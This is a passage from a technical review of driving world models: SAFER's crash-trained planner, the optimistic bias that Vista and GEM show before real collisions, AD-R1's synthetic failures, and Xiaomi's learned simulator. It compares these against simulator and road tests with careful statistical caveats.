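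Most of a plan's score can come from V. At this discount, a car that earned the maximum reward of 1 at every step would collect about 14 points during the imagined 1.6 seconds and about 52 afterwards. The network learns V from the expert's value estimates, so although the planner can depart from the expert's actions, it still relies heavily on the expert's judgement of which situations are good.

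The planner keeps the 16 best candidates and averages them, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher scores. A candidate 4 points below the best one counts 37% as much. The planner then draws 128 new variations around this average and repeats the process once. The car executes the first action of the final average, and the search starts again a tenth of a second later. This search method is called model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. SAFER has 15.5 million parameters and takes 22 milliseconds per decision on one graphics card.

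In one recorded scene, a car was travelling at 8.7 metres per second towards a vehicle ahead, and its driver accelerated and hit the vehicle 1.6 seconds later. The planner chose to brake throughout, which scored 48.5, compared with 45.4 for the cloned policy's proposal and 38.2 for the recorded actions.

### Thirty thousand staged crashes

To reject a bad candidate, the model has to predict where it leads. In SAFER's data, when the expert would have braked for a hazard, collisions followed within 1.6 seconds about half as often if the car braked as if it did not. A careful driver's recordings contain almost no cases where the car failed to brake at such moments. A network trained on them may even learn that braking leads to crashes, because hard braking and danger occur together. To discourage this, Qu and colleagues penalise the network in training whenever it predicts more risk for the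 same actions with harder braking.

They obtained the missing cases by letting other drivers fail in CARLA:

| Driver | Steps | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (Roach) | 10.00 million | 1,669 |
| 13 half-trained agents, with random errors added | 10.05 million | 28,629 |
| Expert, with random errors and scripted mistakes | 2.00 million | 268 |
| Total | 22.06 million | 30,566 |

The total is about 613 hours of driving. The half-trained agents crashed every 35 seconds on average, and even the expert crashed about every ten minutes.

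One scripted mistake keeps the brakes on for 3 to 8 seconds when the car should start moving. The other holds the throttle for 0.5 to 1 second when the expert would brake, but only if the car could still stop in time afterwards. The expert then takes over and recovers.

The expert labels every state with the action it would have taken and its estimate of the state's value, regardless of who is driving. When a driver makes a mistake, the world model learns its consequences and the cloned policy learns the action the expert would have taken. As in DAgger, the policy gets labels for states the expert would seldom reach by itself, although here other drivers reach those states. This makes SAFER's cloned policy a stronger baseline than one trained only on the expert's own drives.

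Levy and colleagues tested the effect of this variety in simulation. Their robot planner inserted a peg in 90% of attempts after training on mixed data, and in 10% after training on the same amount of expert data alone. For attaching a table leg, success fell from 85% to 5%. Nobody has published the same test for SAFER, but SAFER also has to tell good candidates from bad ones.

### What a wrong forecast can cost

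Qu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the planner can lose by relying on its model. The loss is the difference in true value between the best available plan and the chosen one. It can't exceed the model's error on the chosen plan plus its error on the best plan. If each of these errors is at most 2 points, the planner loses at most 4, however large the model's errors on the other candidates are.

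The planner picks a worse plan only if the model overrates that plan, underrates the best one, or both, by enough to close the gap between them. The search tends to pick overrated plans, as the earlier example with unfamiliar manoeuvres showed, so the error on the chosen plan is usually the larger problem. Training on staged crashes reduces this error before the planner drives, and further training on the planner's own driving reduces it in the situations its choices lead to.

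The bound applies to a planner that executes the single highest-scoring plan, whereas SAFER executes an average of plans. The average approaches the best plan as the number of samples grows without limit, but Qu and colleagues acknowledge that 135 samples are far too few when each plan consists of 32 numbers. The "true worth" in the proof also includes the expert's value for the state the car reaches, so the bound does not cover mistakes in the expert's judgement.

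### The cloned policy with and without the planner

The main experiment used 76 CARLA routes of 0.5 to 4.9 kilometres in six towns, two of which supplied no training data. Each version drove every route three times, with different random seeds for the traffic. The driving score follows CARLA's older rule, which multiplies the penalties.

| Version | Driving score | Route completed | Routes finished without a collision | Pedestrians hit per 100 km | Vehicles hit per 100 km | Red lights run per 100 km |
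|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 64.7 | 92.1% | 38.6% | 19.5 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Planner, no collision penalty | 62.0 | 96.5% | 38.2% | 20.6 | 31.7 | 5.7 |
| With collision penalty | 70.2 | 97.8% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.3 |
| With online adaptation | 76.8 | 96.7% | 57.5% | 8.8 | 20.6 | 1.3 |
| With more data | 80.1 | 95.0% | 61.8% | 5.5 | 16.0 | 1.6 |

Planning on predicted rewards and values alone did not beat the cloned policy. The score changed by −2.8 points (95% interval −7.8 to +2.1). The car got stuck in 7.0% of drives instead of 14.9%, but it ran more than four times as many red lights, and its acceleration command changed six times as much from one step to the next.

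The collision penalty raised the score by 8.2 points, mostly because the car hit fewer pedestrians. This version beat the cloned policy by 5.5 points without any further driving. The intervals for single steps in this experiment are about ±5 points, so the 5.5-point advantage is at the edge of what the test can detect.

For online adaptation, the planner drove another million steps, about 28 hours, in the four training towns, and the system used the results to correct its forecasts of states, rewards and collisions. It left the cloned policy and V unchanged because only the expert could have supplied new labels for them. The score rose by 6.6 points. When Qu and colleagues adapted only the forecasts of future states, it rose by 1.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so much of the benefit came from judging the imagined futures better. The score did not improve in the two towns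 where the planner had never practised.

The last version added 6.5 million steps, some of them with scripted pedestrians who walk into the car's path. It had fewer collisions but got stuck more often, and its 3.3-point gain in driving score was not significant.

Looking ahead does not account for all of the gap of more than 15 points between the cloned policy and the final system. The cloned policy was never trained on its own mistakes, and it never drove again after retraining on the added data. DAgger, which improved SimLingo with far fewer samples, could have provided expert labels for a million steps of the cloned policy's own driving. The right comparison for the final planner would have been a cloned policy with equal practice and data.

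Even the final version hit something about every 4.5 kilometres, compared with every 2 kilometres for the cloned policy.

### Collisions the planner did not foresee

The collision predictor appears very accurate on recordings. Qu and colleagues replayed 450 crashes from the training data and gave the model the actions that had caused them. From one second before impact, it put the probability of a collision above 50% in at least 95% of cases. It did so at none of 4,500 moments of uneventful driving.

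The final system hit 47 vehicles and 20 pedestrians while it was moving. In the last 1.6 seconds before impact, the predicted risk of the planner's own plan passed 50% in only three of these 67 collisions (4% of those with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians). This is partly expected, because the planner avoids the crashes it predicts and is left with those it misses. But it also makes a low predicted risk poor evidence that the chosen plan is safe.

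The predictor still seems to be useful. At 315 moments, it estimated a collision risk above 50% for the cloned policy's proposal. The planner nearly always found an alternative with a low predicted risk, and in 92% of these cases no collision followed within three seconds. It is unknown how many of the original proposals would have ended in a crash.

Pedestrians are harder to forecast than traffic lights. In recordings where the light changed within 1.6 seconds, an earlier version of the model predicted the new colour 77% of the time. When a pedestrian came near the car's path, it was right 57% of the time, only slightly more than the 51% it would have scored by reusing its estimate of the current scene.

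### Other methods trained on the same crashes

Qu and colleagues also trained four reinforcement learning methods on all of SAFER's recordings, including the added pedestrian scenes. These methods had the same top-down input and drove the same routes.

| Method | How it chooses actions | Driving score | Route completed | Drives that ended with the car stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | policy trained in imagined rollouts | 82 | 94% | 12% |
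| SAFER | planning with a world model | 80 | 95% | 11% |
| IQL | policy trained on estimated values of recorded actions | 73 | 88% | 22% |
| TD3+BC | reinforcement learning with a cloning term | 63 | 84% | 30% |
| TD-MPC2 | planning with a world model | 43 | 70% | 53% |

DreamerV3 is the most informative model to compare with SAFER because it does not plan while driving. Its score does not differ significantly from SAFER's, and it hit fewer pedestrians (1.1 per 100 kilometres against 5.5). It used neither the expert's labels nor online practice, though it did use the expert's image encoder. Like SAFER, TD-MPC2 plans while driving, but it came last. In this comparison, planning while driving was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score.

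SAFER's headline figure of 95% route completion is the highest in a longer list that also includes camera-based systems. The figures for the camera-based systems come from earlier publications, and SAFER's exact input gives it a large advantage over them. Qu and colleagues say that the list does not rank complete driving systems. It contains no camera-based system newer than 2023, so SimLingo and TransFuser v6 are missing.

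The second simulator, MetaDrive, replays traffic from real Waymo recordings. In it, SAFER receives 101 numbers as input, such as the distances to vehicles and road edges in many directions. It drove 100 test scenes twice, once in the recorded traffic and once with another vehicle steered to cause a collision. The reward mostly measures progress along the route, and the first contact with a vehicle ends the drive.

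| Method | Reward, recorded traffic | Crash rate | Reward, hostile vehicle | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 53.4 | 18.6% | 49.0 | 31.4% |
| CurricuVLM | 52.3 | 16.0% | 48.9 | 25.1% |
| DreamerV3 | 46.3 | 19.4% | 39.4 | 44.3% |
| Behaviour cloning | 29.7 | 20.6% | 27.4 | 33.7% |

SAFER had the highest reward in both settings, but its lead over CurricuVLM was smaller than the variation between runs. CurricuVLM, which learns from scenarios chosen to expose the current policy's weaknesses, crashed less often than SAFER. SAFER crashed in almost as many scenes as the cloned policy but drove much farther, so it had about 40% fewer crashes per distance driven. The cloning figures come from the CurricuVLM paper and describe a different cloned policy from SAFER's own, so this comparison, unlike the CARLA test, does not isolate the effect of planning.

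### A forecast that needs no training

A planner that has exact positions can also predict traffic by assuming that every other road user keeps its present speed and direction. Qu and colleagues did not test SAFER with this constant-velocity forecast, so the CARLA results do not show whether SAFER needed to learn its dynamics.

*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) does make this comparison, with a simpler driver. The driver is Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers. Every half second, it chooses whether to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. A small language model serves as the world model. It reads the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as text and predicts, for each option, how those vehicles will move over the next two seconds. Ordinary code turns the predictions into short collision warnings, which Jev reads before it chooses.

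The test used recordings from two congested California freeways, in a dataset called NGSIM. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths until the test car got in their way, and then reacted according to a car-following rule. Each version drove 500 episodes:

| Forecast | Episodes with a collision | Safe actions wrongly flagged as dangerous | Time to stop on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | – | – |
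| Constant velocity | 1.8% | 17.0% | 3.4 s |
| Learned world model | 2.8% | 10.0% | 1.8 s |
| Copy of the simulator | 0.0% | – | 1.5 s |

The false-alarm rates come from a separate set of 250 episodes. Looking ahead prevented nearly all the collisions, and the untrained forecast did this at least as well as the learned one. The car crashed in nine episodes with the untrained forecast (1.8%) and in fourteen with the learned one (2.8%). In ten episodes it crashed only with the learned forecast, and in five only with the untrained one. If the two forecasts were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time.

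The learned model raised fewer false alarms than the constant-velocity forecast because it had learned that other drivers react. Suppose a car follows 4 metres behind in slow traffic. If the following car's speed never changed, half a second of braking at 5 metres per second squared by the car in front would cause a rear-end collision within two seconds. In reality the driver behind would brake too. The constant-velocity forecast therefore flagged slowing down as dangerous in 69% of decisions after a request to stop, compared with 37% for the learned model, and the car took almost twice as long to stop when using it. However, the constant-velocity forecast caught slightly more of the actions that actually led to a collision (95.1% against 91.3%).

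In a simulated motorway merge, the collision rates were again close, at 2.8% with the constant-velocity forecast and 2.4% with the learned model. All of these tests used exact positions and only five possible manoeuvres.

Simple forecasts had done well before. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that tries five speeds and three positions in the lane, predicts other road users at constant velocity and picks the best of the 15 results. In nuPlan with reactive traffic, it scored 92, or 86 without the forecast. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 72. The planner's scoring rule closely resembled the benchmark's, which helped, but a version combined with a learned component also won the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

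Learned forecasts may help more when the planner can use them fully. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) paired several predictors with two planners in 50 nuPlan scenes where road users' paths crossed or merged. With the simpler planner, which considers only the most likely future of each road user, a predictor that assumes constant velocity scored 0.697, level with the best learned predictors. However, the car collided in 18% of scenes with that predictor, compared with 10% to 16% with the learned ones. With the other planner, which prepares for several possible futures at once, the learned predictors scored between 0.790 and 0.850, while a set of simple motion rules scored 0.748. SAFER's world model predicts one future for each candidate plan, so its planner cannot prepare separately for a pedestrian who waits and one who steps out.

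## Whether driving world models can foresee a crash

SAFER's world model learned from about 30,000 collisions that Qu and colleagues collected in a simulator. Recordings from real roads contain almost no collisions for a model to learn from. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a paper from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests what models trained on such recordings predict half a second before a real collision.

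### Dangers that always pass

Most driving world models are trained on datasets, such as nuScenes and NAVSIM, that consist almost entirely of collision-free driving. These datasets contain dangerous moments, but the driver or safety operator nearly always avoided a crash. The Wisconsin researchers call this survivorship bias, because a model learns what follows danger only from encounters that ended safely.

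Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 moments like the earlier braking example, in which the car ahead brakes and the driver behind brakes too. In every one, the gap shrinks and then stops shrinking. A model can fit these recordings by learning that braking keeps the cars apart, or by learning that gaps between cars never close completely. The two rules lead to different predictions only when the driver behind does not brake, which never happens in the dataset.

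A policy cloned from the same 1,000 moments correctly learns to brake, even though a world model trained on them may not learn what happens if the car doesn't brake.

### Half a second before impact

The researchers tested Vista (2024) and GEM (2025), two openly available video generators that predict what a front camera will record as the car follows a given path. They took 100 dashcam videos from the MM-AU dataset in which the filming car was involved in an accident. Each model received one image and the path the car actually took, but nothing about how the other road users would move. It generated 25 frames, and the researchers judged by eye whether the video contained a collision. They also ran the models on calm clips to count false collisions.

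| Model | Collision predicted, 100 accident clips | False collision, 50 calm MM-AU clips | False collision, 100 nuScenes clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | at most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | at most 1% |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% | at most 1% |

The neutral world model is the researchers' own. Vista and GEM also did poorly when the prediction started 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds before impact.

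Vista and GEM most often avoided the crash by moving the filming car off its commanded path, for example by stopping it short. In other videos, the two vehicles moved at the same speed or the scene froze, so the gap stopped closing. These two outcomes account for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In the remaining misses, the other road user swerved, changed speed or faded from view. In one recording, a van crosses in front of the car just before they collide. The van vanishes in Vista's version, and the car stops in GEM's.

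### Adding crashes to the training data

The neutral model starts from a general video generator, Stable Video Diffusion. The researchers trained it on nuScenes and on MM-AU, including 6,194 crash clips. To balance the data, they repeated clips that contained turns, and crashes then made up 41% of the training samples.

They also changed the training loss. A pedestrian 16 pixels wide and 32 pixels high covers only 0.3% of the model's image, so a loss that treats every part of the picture equally hardly changes when the pedestrian is in the wrong place. The new loss multiplies the error in each cell of the compressed video by

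weight = 1 + A

where A is larger in cells that belong to other road users. The researchers scale A so that its squares add up to 1 over the clip. If the only road user covers k cells evenly, each of those cells gets an extra weight of 1/√k. A pedestrian who fills 2 by 4 cells in all 25 frames gets 7% more weight, and a car that fills 10 by 10 cells gets 2% more.

These are small changes, so the accident videos probably account for most of the improvement. The researchers tested a version without the weighting only to see how closely generated road users followed prescribed movements. They report no crash test for that version or for one trained without the accident videos.

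The drawback is more false collisions on calm footage that resembles the accident videos, where they appeared in four of 50 clips. Even the rate of at most 1% on nuScenes could be too high for a warning system, because crashes are so rare. Suppose one in every 10,000 four-second stretches of driving ends in a crash, which is far more than any normal driver has. A model with 86% detection and 1% false collisions would raise about 100 false alarms for each crash it caught. False collisions matter less for a planner that only compares paths, since they affect its choice only if they make a good path score below a bad one.

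### Other reasons for the gap

Unlike Vista and GEM, the neutral model had trained on other videos from MM-AU, the dataset that supplied the accident clips. Some of Vista's and GEM's failures may therefore have occurred because the dashcam footage was unfamiliar. Training a version on only MM-AU's calm clips would separate this effect from that of the lack of crashes in the training data.

The path given to the models may also reveal the outcome. It consists of the car's position at four later moments, the first about 0.8 seconds after the start. In the half-second test, all four positions come after the impact. A model can learn from thousands of crash clips that a path that stops abruptly or jerks sideways suggests a crash. The researchers smoothed the paths, which weakens this clue but may not remove it.

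Each model generated only one video per clip, which gives a crude measure of the probability the model assigns to a crash. If Vista gave every accident clip a 9% chance of a collision, generating ten videos per clip would produce at least one collision for about 61% of those clips. For calm clips with a 2% chance, the figure would be about 18%. A planner could use that difference, but nobody has tested whether Vista's predictions vary in this way.

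Judging the videos by eye is a smaller concern. The researchers hid the model names and shuffled the videos, and disagreements about whether two blurred vehicles touched can hardly explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points. But a video counted as correct if it contained any collision, even one at the wrong moment or with the wrong vehicle.

Newer models may do better than Vista and GEM. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the car in generated videos strays from its commanded path. On nuPlan recordings, the average error was 18.6 metres for Vista and 2.8 metres for the more recent Cosmos3. In the Wisconsin test, which did not include Cosmos3, the most common way the car avoided the crash was by leaving its path.

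Half a second is very little warning. A car travelling at 15 metres per second is 7.5 metres from a stationary obstacle half a second before impact. Even if it immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it still hits the obstacle at about 10 metres per second.

### Choosing between two plans

The researchers also used the models to choose between two paths. For each path, a model generates four seconds of video, and an object detector estimates how close other road users come. The score resembles PDMS:

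reward = S × (5 × TTC + 5 × P + 2 × C) / 12

S is 1 if nobody comes within half a metre of the car. If somebody does after t seconds, S is 0.5 × t/4. TTC falls if somebody comes within a metre, and C rates comfort. P usually rewards distance covered, but it rewards slowing down if the model predicts that carrying on as before would be dangerous. If the model fails to predict a collision, S stays at 1 and P also favours speed.

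The first test used 200 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two driving policies produced a plan with a PDMS above 0.9 and the other produced a plan below 0.2. Each policy had the better plan in half of the scenes. Choosing between the plans with Vista gave an average PDMS of 0.637, and choosing with the neutral model gave 0.783. Always choosing the better plan would have given 0.959.

*ReSim*, whose authors include several of Vista's creators, reports a similar test on 300 other scenes. The two candidate plans came from TransFuser and its camera-only version. The table gives both results on the 100-point scale. The scenes and plans differ between columns, so only scores within a column are comparable.

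| Method | Wisconsin test | ReSim test |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 48 to 58 | 47 |
| Vista | 63.7 | 59.2 |
| Average of the two plans | – | 66.8 |
| ReSim without simulator data | – | 69.7 |
| ReSim | – | 74.1 |
| Neutral world model | 78.3 | – |
| Perfect choice | 95.9 | 94.2 |

The coin-flip figures follow from the scores of the candidate plans. In the Wisconsin test, Vista must have picked the better plan in about 58% to 66% of scenes and the neutral model in 77% to 82%, depending on how badly the failed plans scored. The neutral model's advantage is too large to be due to chance, but it still chose a failing plan in about one scene in five. One possible reason is that the reward, unlike PDMS, has no term for leaving the road.

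In ReSim's test, averaging the two plans beat using Vista to choose between them. The Wisconsin researchers did not report an averaging baseline. To improve on Vista, ReSim added 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator, some of them recorded by a car that steered and changed speed at random. These clips raised its score by 4.4 points, so a model can learn about bad driving on real roads partly from simulated driving.

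The constant-velocity forecast from the freeway tests with Jev would be another useful baseline. Qu and colleagues found that it would have caught 85% of the dangerous actions, compared with 93% for the learned model at the same false-alarm rate.

### Six trials with a dummy

In the second test, a safety operator drove a van while the researchers pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across its path, sometimes from behind a parked car. The researchers later took ten images from each of six trials and had the models choose between continuing and braking. They counted the operator's action as correct.

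| Model | Correct before the crossing | Correct after it began |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| Neutral world model | 90% | 100% |

In one image with the dummy crossing, the neutral model assigned a reward of 0.06 to continuing and 0.98 to braking, while Vista assigned 0.75 to continuing and 0.59 to braking. The neutral model made three mistakes, all of them braking early, in the last image before the dummy moved into the path.

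These trials partly address the objection about familiar footage, because neither model had trained on images from the van. They also avoid the problem of paths that reveal an impact, since no impact took place. But the 60 images came from six short drives, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests, and the van travelled at only 2 to 4 metres per second.

The operator was also already slowing down in the images taken after the crossing began, so a rule that continued whatever the operator was doing would have been right all 60 times. The trials therefore do not show that the neutral model would have started braking in time. The model also could not have driven the van, because it takes 23 seconds to generate one video.

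### Crashes made from safe recordings

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) described the same fault a year earlier in *AD-R1* and called it optimistic bias. Their world model predicts which cells of a three-dimensional grid around the car will be occupied. To create examples of failure, they take a safe nuScenes recording and replace the car's path with one that leads off the road, into a fixed object or towards another road user. They then recalculate the grid from the car's new positions. The other road users keep moving as recorded, and the clips do not simulate the effects of a collision, so they mainly teach the model that obstacles do not disappear when a car drives at them.

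A further loss penalises any distance between the predicted car and its commanded path, targeting the most common failure of Vista and GEM. Yan and colleagues call the resulting model an impartial world model.

The benchmark in *AD-R1* (2026) measures how well a model predicts the occupied space around the car's path in unsafe manoeuvres, with 100 as a perfect score. The impartial model scored 45.9, and two models trained only on safe driving scored 14.2 and 21.4. The comparison favours the impartial model because, according to the paper's supplement, the 450 test clips came from the same procedure as its 1,800 synthetic training clips.

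The effect on a driving policy is more informative. Yan and colleagues took DiffusionDrive, which had learned by imitation, and trained it further by reinforcement learning on each world model's predictions:

| Training | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 88.1 |
| Further training with an optimistic world model | 85.3 |
| With synthetic failures added | 89.1 |
| With the changes to the model as well | 89.3 |
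| With the full reward | 89.8 |

The optimistic model made the cloned policy worse, as one would expect if reinforcement learning strengthened manoeuvres whose dangers the model failed to predict.

The impartial model helped mainly by raising progress from 82.2% to 84.8% and compliance with the drivable area from 96.2% to 97.5%. The collision rate fell only from 1.8% to 1.6%, a difference of about 24 of NAVSIM's 12,000 scenes, and the time-to-collision score hardly changed. A second planner, ReCogDrive, scored 91.9, compared with 90.8 after its original reinforcement learning.

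Adding more failures does not always help. DiffusionDrive scored 89.8 when synthetic clips made up 20% of the training samples. At 50%, it scored 87.4, which is below the original cloned policy. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to the clips' simplified physics.

### When a safe forecast is right

Other drivers often prevent a crash by braking or making room. If a car changes lanes and the driver behind yields, a world model should predict no collision. Wang and colleagues built ReactDrive to predict such reactions. It estimates how nearby road users will move in response to the car's path, then uses that estimate to guide the video it generates. *CausalDrive* (2026) also predicts reactions without receiving the other vehicles' future positions, and reports fewer false collisions in generated driving tests.

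Wang and colleagues count a lower collision rate in the generated videos as an improvement. On Waymo recordings, the rate was 0.26% for ReactDrive and 0.47% for Cosmos3. This measure makes sense for ordinary traffic, but a model that never predicts a crash would score perfectly. A fair test needs matched situations where other drivers could and could not prevent the crash.

A model can also miss a hazard because its input contains no sign of it. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied 186 CARLA cases, many with a car emerging from a side street after the model's input had ended. They scored each prediction from 0 (a scene without the event) to 1 (the event as it happened). Vista scored 0.38 and another generator, DrivingWorld, scored 0.31. Adding evidence from later in the recording raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67. Investigators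 can use this method after an accident, but a car on the road has no later recording and must allow for vehicles it cannot yet see.

A world model may correctly predict a crash but get the details wrong. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* that convincing videos of collisions often break basic laws such as the conservation of momentum. These errors hardly matter when a planner only has to reject the path that crashes, but they do matter when every path leads to a collision and the planner has to find the mildest one.

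The same optimism appears in some world models for robots. *MiraBench* (2026) found it in 83.3% of one model's clips and 3.4% of another's, with about 30 clips for each.

### Rejecting a plan and choosing one

Cloned policies and world models trained on collision-free recordings both lack examples of crashes. A cloned policy never has to evaluate a manoeuvre that no recorded driver attempted, but a planner using a world model does, and it can approve a dangerous manoeuvre if the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome.

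The harm from crashes that a world model fails to foresee depends on how much freedom the planner has. Suppose a cloned policy proposes a dangerous plan in 2 of every 100 critical moments, and the world model can only reject that plan and make the car stop safely instead. A model that detects 86% of crashes would leave about 0.3 dangerous plans per 100 moments, and one that detects 9% would leave about 1.8. Ignoring unnecessary stops, both are safer than the cloned policy alone.

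If the planner can choose any plan, and every critical moment offers a dangerous one that makes more progress, it will choose the dangerous plan whenever the model fails to predict the crash. That happens 14 times in 100 with the better model and 91 times in 100 with the worse one, so with either model the planner is much more dangerous than the cloned policy alone. Real situations are usually less dangerous than this, because a planner that replans every tenth of a second may detect a danger it missed at first. SAFER's planner has similar freedom to choose plans and still drove better than its cloned policy, but only after Qu and colleagues added a collision penalty learned from crashes.

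## Learned simulators in industry: Xiaomi, Waymo, Wayve and Tesla

The Wisconsin researchers' model takes 23 seconds to generate one video, far too slow to choose a car's next action. The delay matters much less in a data centre, where companies can run a world model to train a policy, as comma.ai does, or to test one before release. The Chinese car maker Xiaomi describes both uses in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (November 2026) and compares simulated results with tests of real cars.

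### One reconstructed scene for seven cameras

The first version, *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026), appeared in May and already combined reconstructed scenes with generated video. The second version can generate video for up to seven cameras at once. The views have to agree, so a van that leaves the front camera's view must appear in the side camera's at the right place and time.

A reconstruction network turns recorded images into 3D Gaussians, soft coloured blobs that each have a position, size, orientation and opacity. It keeps the blobs of buildings and road surfaces in fixed positions. Each moving object has its own set of blobs, which moves as a unit. To draw the scene at time i from camera position p, a renderer R combines them:

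image = R(static blobs + T₁(i) × blobs of object 1 + T₂(i) × blobs of object 2 + …, p)

Here T₁(i) places object 1 at its position at time i. If the policy steers the car half a metre to the left, the renderer draws the same street from half a metre further left.

Like comma.ai's shifted images, these renderings have holes where no camera recorded a surface. Their depth is also imprecise. On Waymo recordings, the typical error for moving objects was 4.0 metres, down from 6.1 in the first version. The renderings therefore only guide a second network, a video generator based on the open model Wan2.2. The generator can also receive a drawing of lanes, vehicles and traffic lights. To train it to repair renderings, Xiaomi's researchers damaged some, for example by cutting holes behind obstacles, and had it produce the original video.

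To reduce the computation needed to generate video for seven cameras, the generator alternates between comparing moments within one camera and comparing cameras at one moment. With N cameras and T moments, this takes computation in proportion to TN(N + T), whereas comparing every part of the video with every other takes N²T². For seven cameras and 100 moments, that is about 75,000 units instead of 490,000. Together with a more efficient way of comparing moments, this cut the main network's time for two compressed frames from 6.5 to 1.7 seconds on one graphics card. For simulation, Xiaomi spreads the work over eight cards.

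The training data include few crashes. About 78,000 of the 12.6 million clips (0.6%) come from a collection of rare and dangerous events, which the researchers took from simulators, other video generators and public footage. They left this collection out of the last training stage, which produces the fast version for simulation. In one published example, the model generates a rear-end collision in which the gap closes steadily until the vehicles touch. A single selected example does not show how often the model would predict a crash that really happened, which the Wisconsin researchers measured for Vista and GEM.

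### A reward calculated from positions

During training, the policy receives generated images and plans a path. A controller follows the path, and a simple model of the car's motion calculates its new position. The world model then generates what the cameras would record from there.

The reward does not come from these images. A program calculates it from the map and the outlines of the car and the obstacles, as a weighted sum of six terms:

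- Progress is the distance moved forward in a step, divided by 5 metres and limited to between −1 and 1.
- The drivable-area term is the share of the car's four corners that are on the road.
- The time-to-collision term is 0 if a collision is at least 3 seconds away and falls steadily to −1 at 1.5 seconds or less.
- The collision term is −1 if the car's outline overlaps an obstacle's, and 0 otherwise.
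- The off-road term is −1 if the car is badly off the road, and 0 otherwise.
- The comfort term penalises excessive speed, acceleration, turning rate and jerk.

A car that is 20 metres behind another and closing at 8 metres per second is 2.5 seconds from hitting it, so its time-to-collision term is −(3 − 2.5)/1.5, or −0.33. At a closing speed of 12 metres per second, the term would be −0.89.

This design avoids the worst fault of Vista and GEM because the learned model supplies the view, while ordinary geometry determines whether the car has crashed. If a van fades from the generated video, the program still has the van's position and records a crash if the car hits it. But the policy may then receive a penalty for hitting something that was missing from its images.

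Those positions have to be realistic too. In one published scene, a policy waits behind a stopped vehicle until another vehicle rear-ends it. A real driver would normally brake, but a simulated vehicle that only repeats its recorded movement would not. If simulated traffic generally behaves this way, waiting is more dangerous in the simulator than on the road, and training will push the policy towards overtaking.

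The policy improves through PPO, the algorithm that Jaeger and colleagues used in CARLA. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A how much better the result was than expected. PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip keeps ρ within the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, an action that turned out well earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. This keeps a few lucky drives from changing the policy too much in one update.

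### Four collisions in a familiar simulator

Xiaomi's researchers trained the policy on scenes from NAVSIM's training and validation data and tested it on 1,000 scenes from the test set. They compared it with two end-to-end policies, DrivoR and ST-JEPA, that had not practised in the simulator:

| Policy | Scenes with a collision | Scenes completed | Minimum time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
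| DrivoR | 1.4% | 80.3% | 0.50 s | 81.0% |
| ST-JEPA | 1.2% | 95.2% | 0.61 s | 84.7% |
| Practice in the world model | 0.4% | 96.3% | 0.74 s | 84.5% |

The collision rates correspond to 14, 12 and 4 scenes. If two policies were equally safe and never crashed in the same scene, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 14 to 4 about 3% of the time. The improvement is probably real within this simulator, but its size is uncertain.

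The test also favoured the policy that had practised in simulation. The test scenes were new, but they ran in the same kind of simulator as the training, and the training reward covered most of what the test measured. DrivoR and ST-JEPA had not trained on the generated images they had to drive from. The policy that practised may be better at driving, or it may have adapted to the simulator's images and traffic, as the *Doom* agent adapted to its model's flaws. Testing all three policies in a simulator with a different design, such as HUGSIM, would help show which explanation is right.

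The comparison does not show that practice requires generated video either, because it includes no policy that practised on the reconstructed scenes alone, or on plain boxes like those Rowe and colleagues used. It also includes no policy that spent the same time in the simulator learning from an expert's corrections, as in DAgger.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports a better-controlled experiment on another use of the model, supplying features to a planner. The researchers trained the same planner with and without these features, keeping the data and training budget fixed. Its PDMS was 95.3 with the features and 94.9 without them, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. With the features, the planner made more progress (93.6 against 92.8) but did slightly worse on time to collision (96.6 against 97.0). The 0.4-point gain in PDMS could be chance variation between training runs, and it fits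 the earlier pattern that learned prediction adds little to a strong planner.

### Six policy versions on the road

To check the simulator, Xiaomi's researchers ran six versions of the company's driving policy in it and compared the results with tests of real vehicles. They report a correlation of r = −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. A correlation near −1 or 1 means that the points lie close to a straight line. The six versions ranked in the same order in simulation and on the road.

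The researchers do not explain why the correlation is negative. If both tests counted dangerous events, it would mean that versions with more events in simulation tended to have fewer on the road, which contradicts the matching order. One measure probably rises as driving improves, such as a safety score, while the other falls, such as the number of dangerous events per kilometre. Agreement between the two tests would then produce a negative correlation.

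Six points leave a lot of uncertainty about the strength of the relationship. The usual method converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n points. Ignoring the sign, a correlation of 0.88 gives z = 1.38. With six points, the 95% interval is 1.38 ± 1.13, which converts back to a correlation between 0.24 and 0.99. For late braking, the interval is 0.09 to 0.98. A correlation of 0.88 would mean that the simulated results account for 77% of the variation between versions on the road. At 0.24, they would account for only 6%. Twenty versions with the same correlation would narrow the interval to between 0.72 and 0.95.

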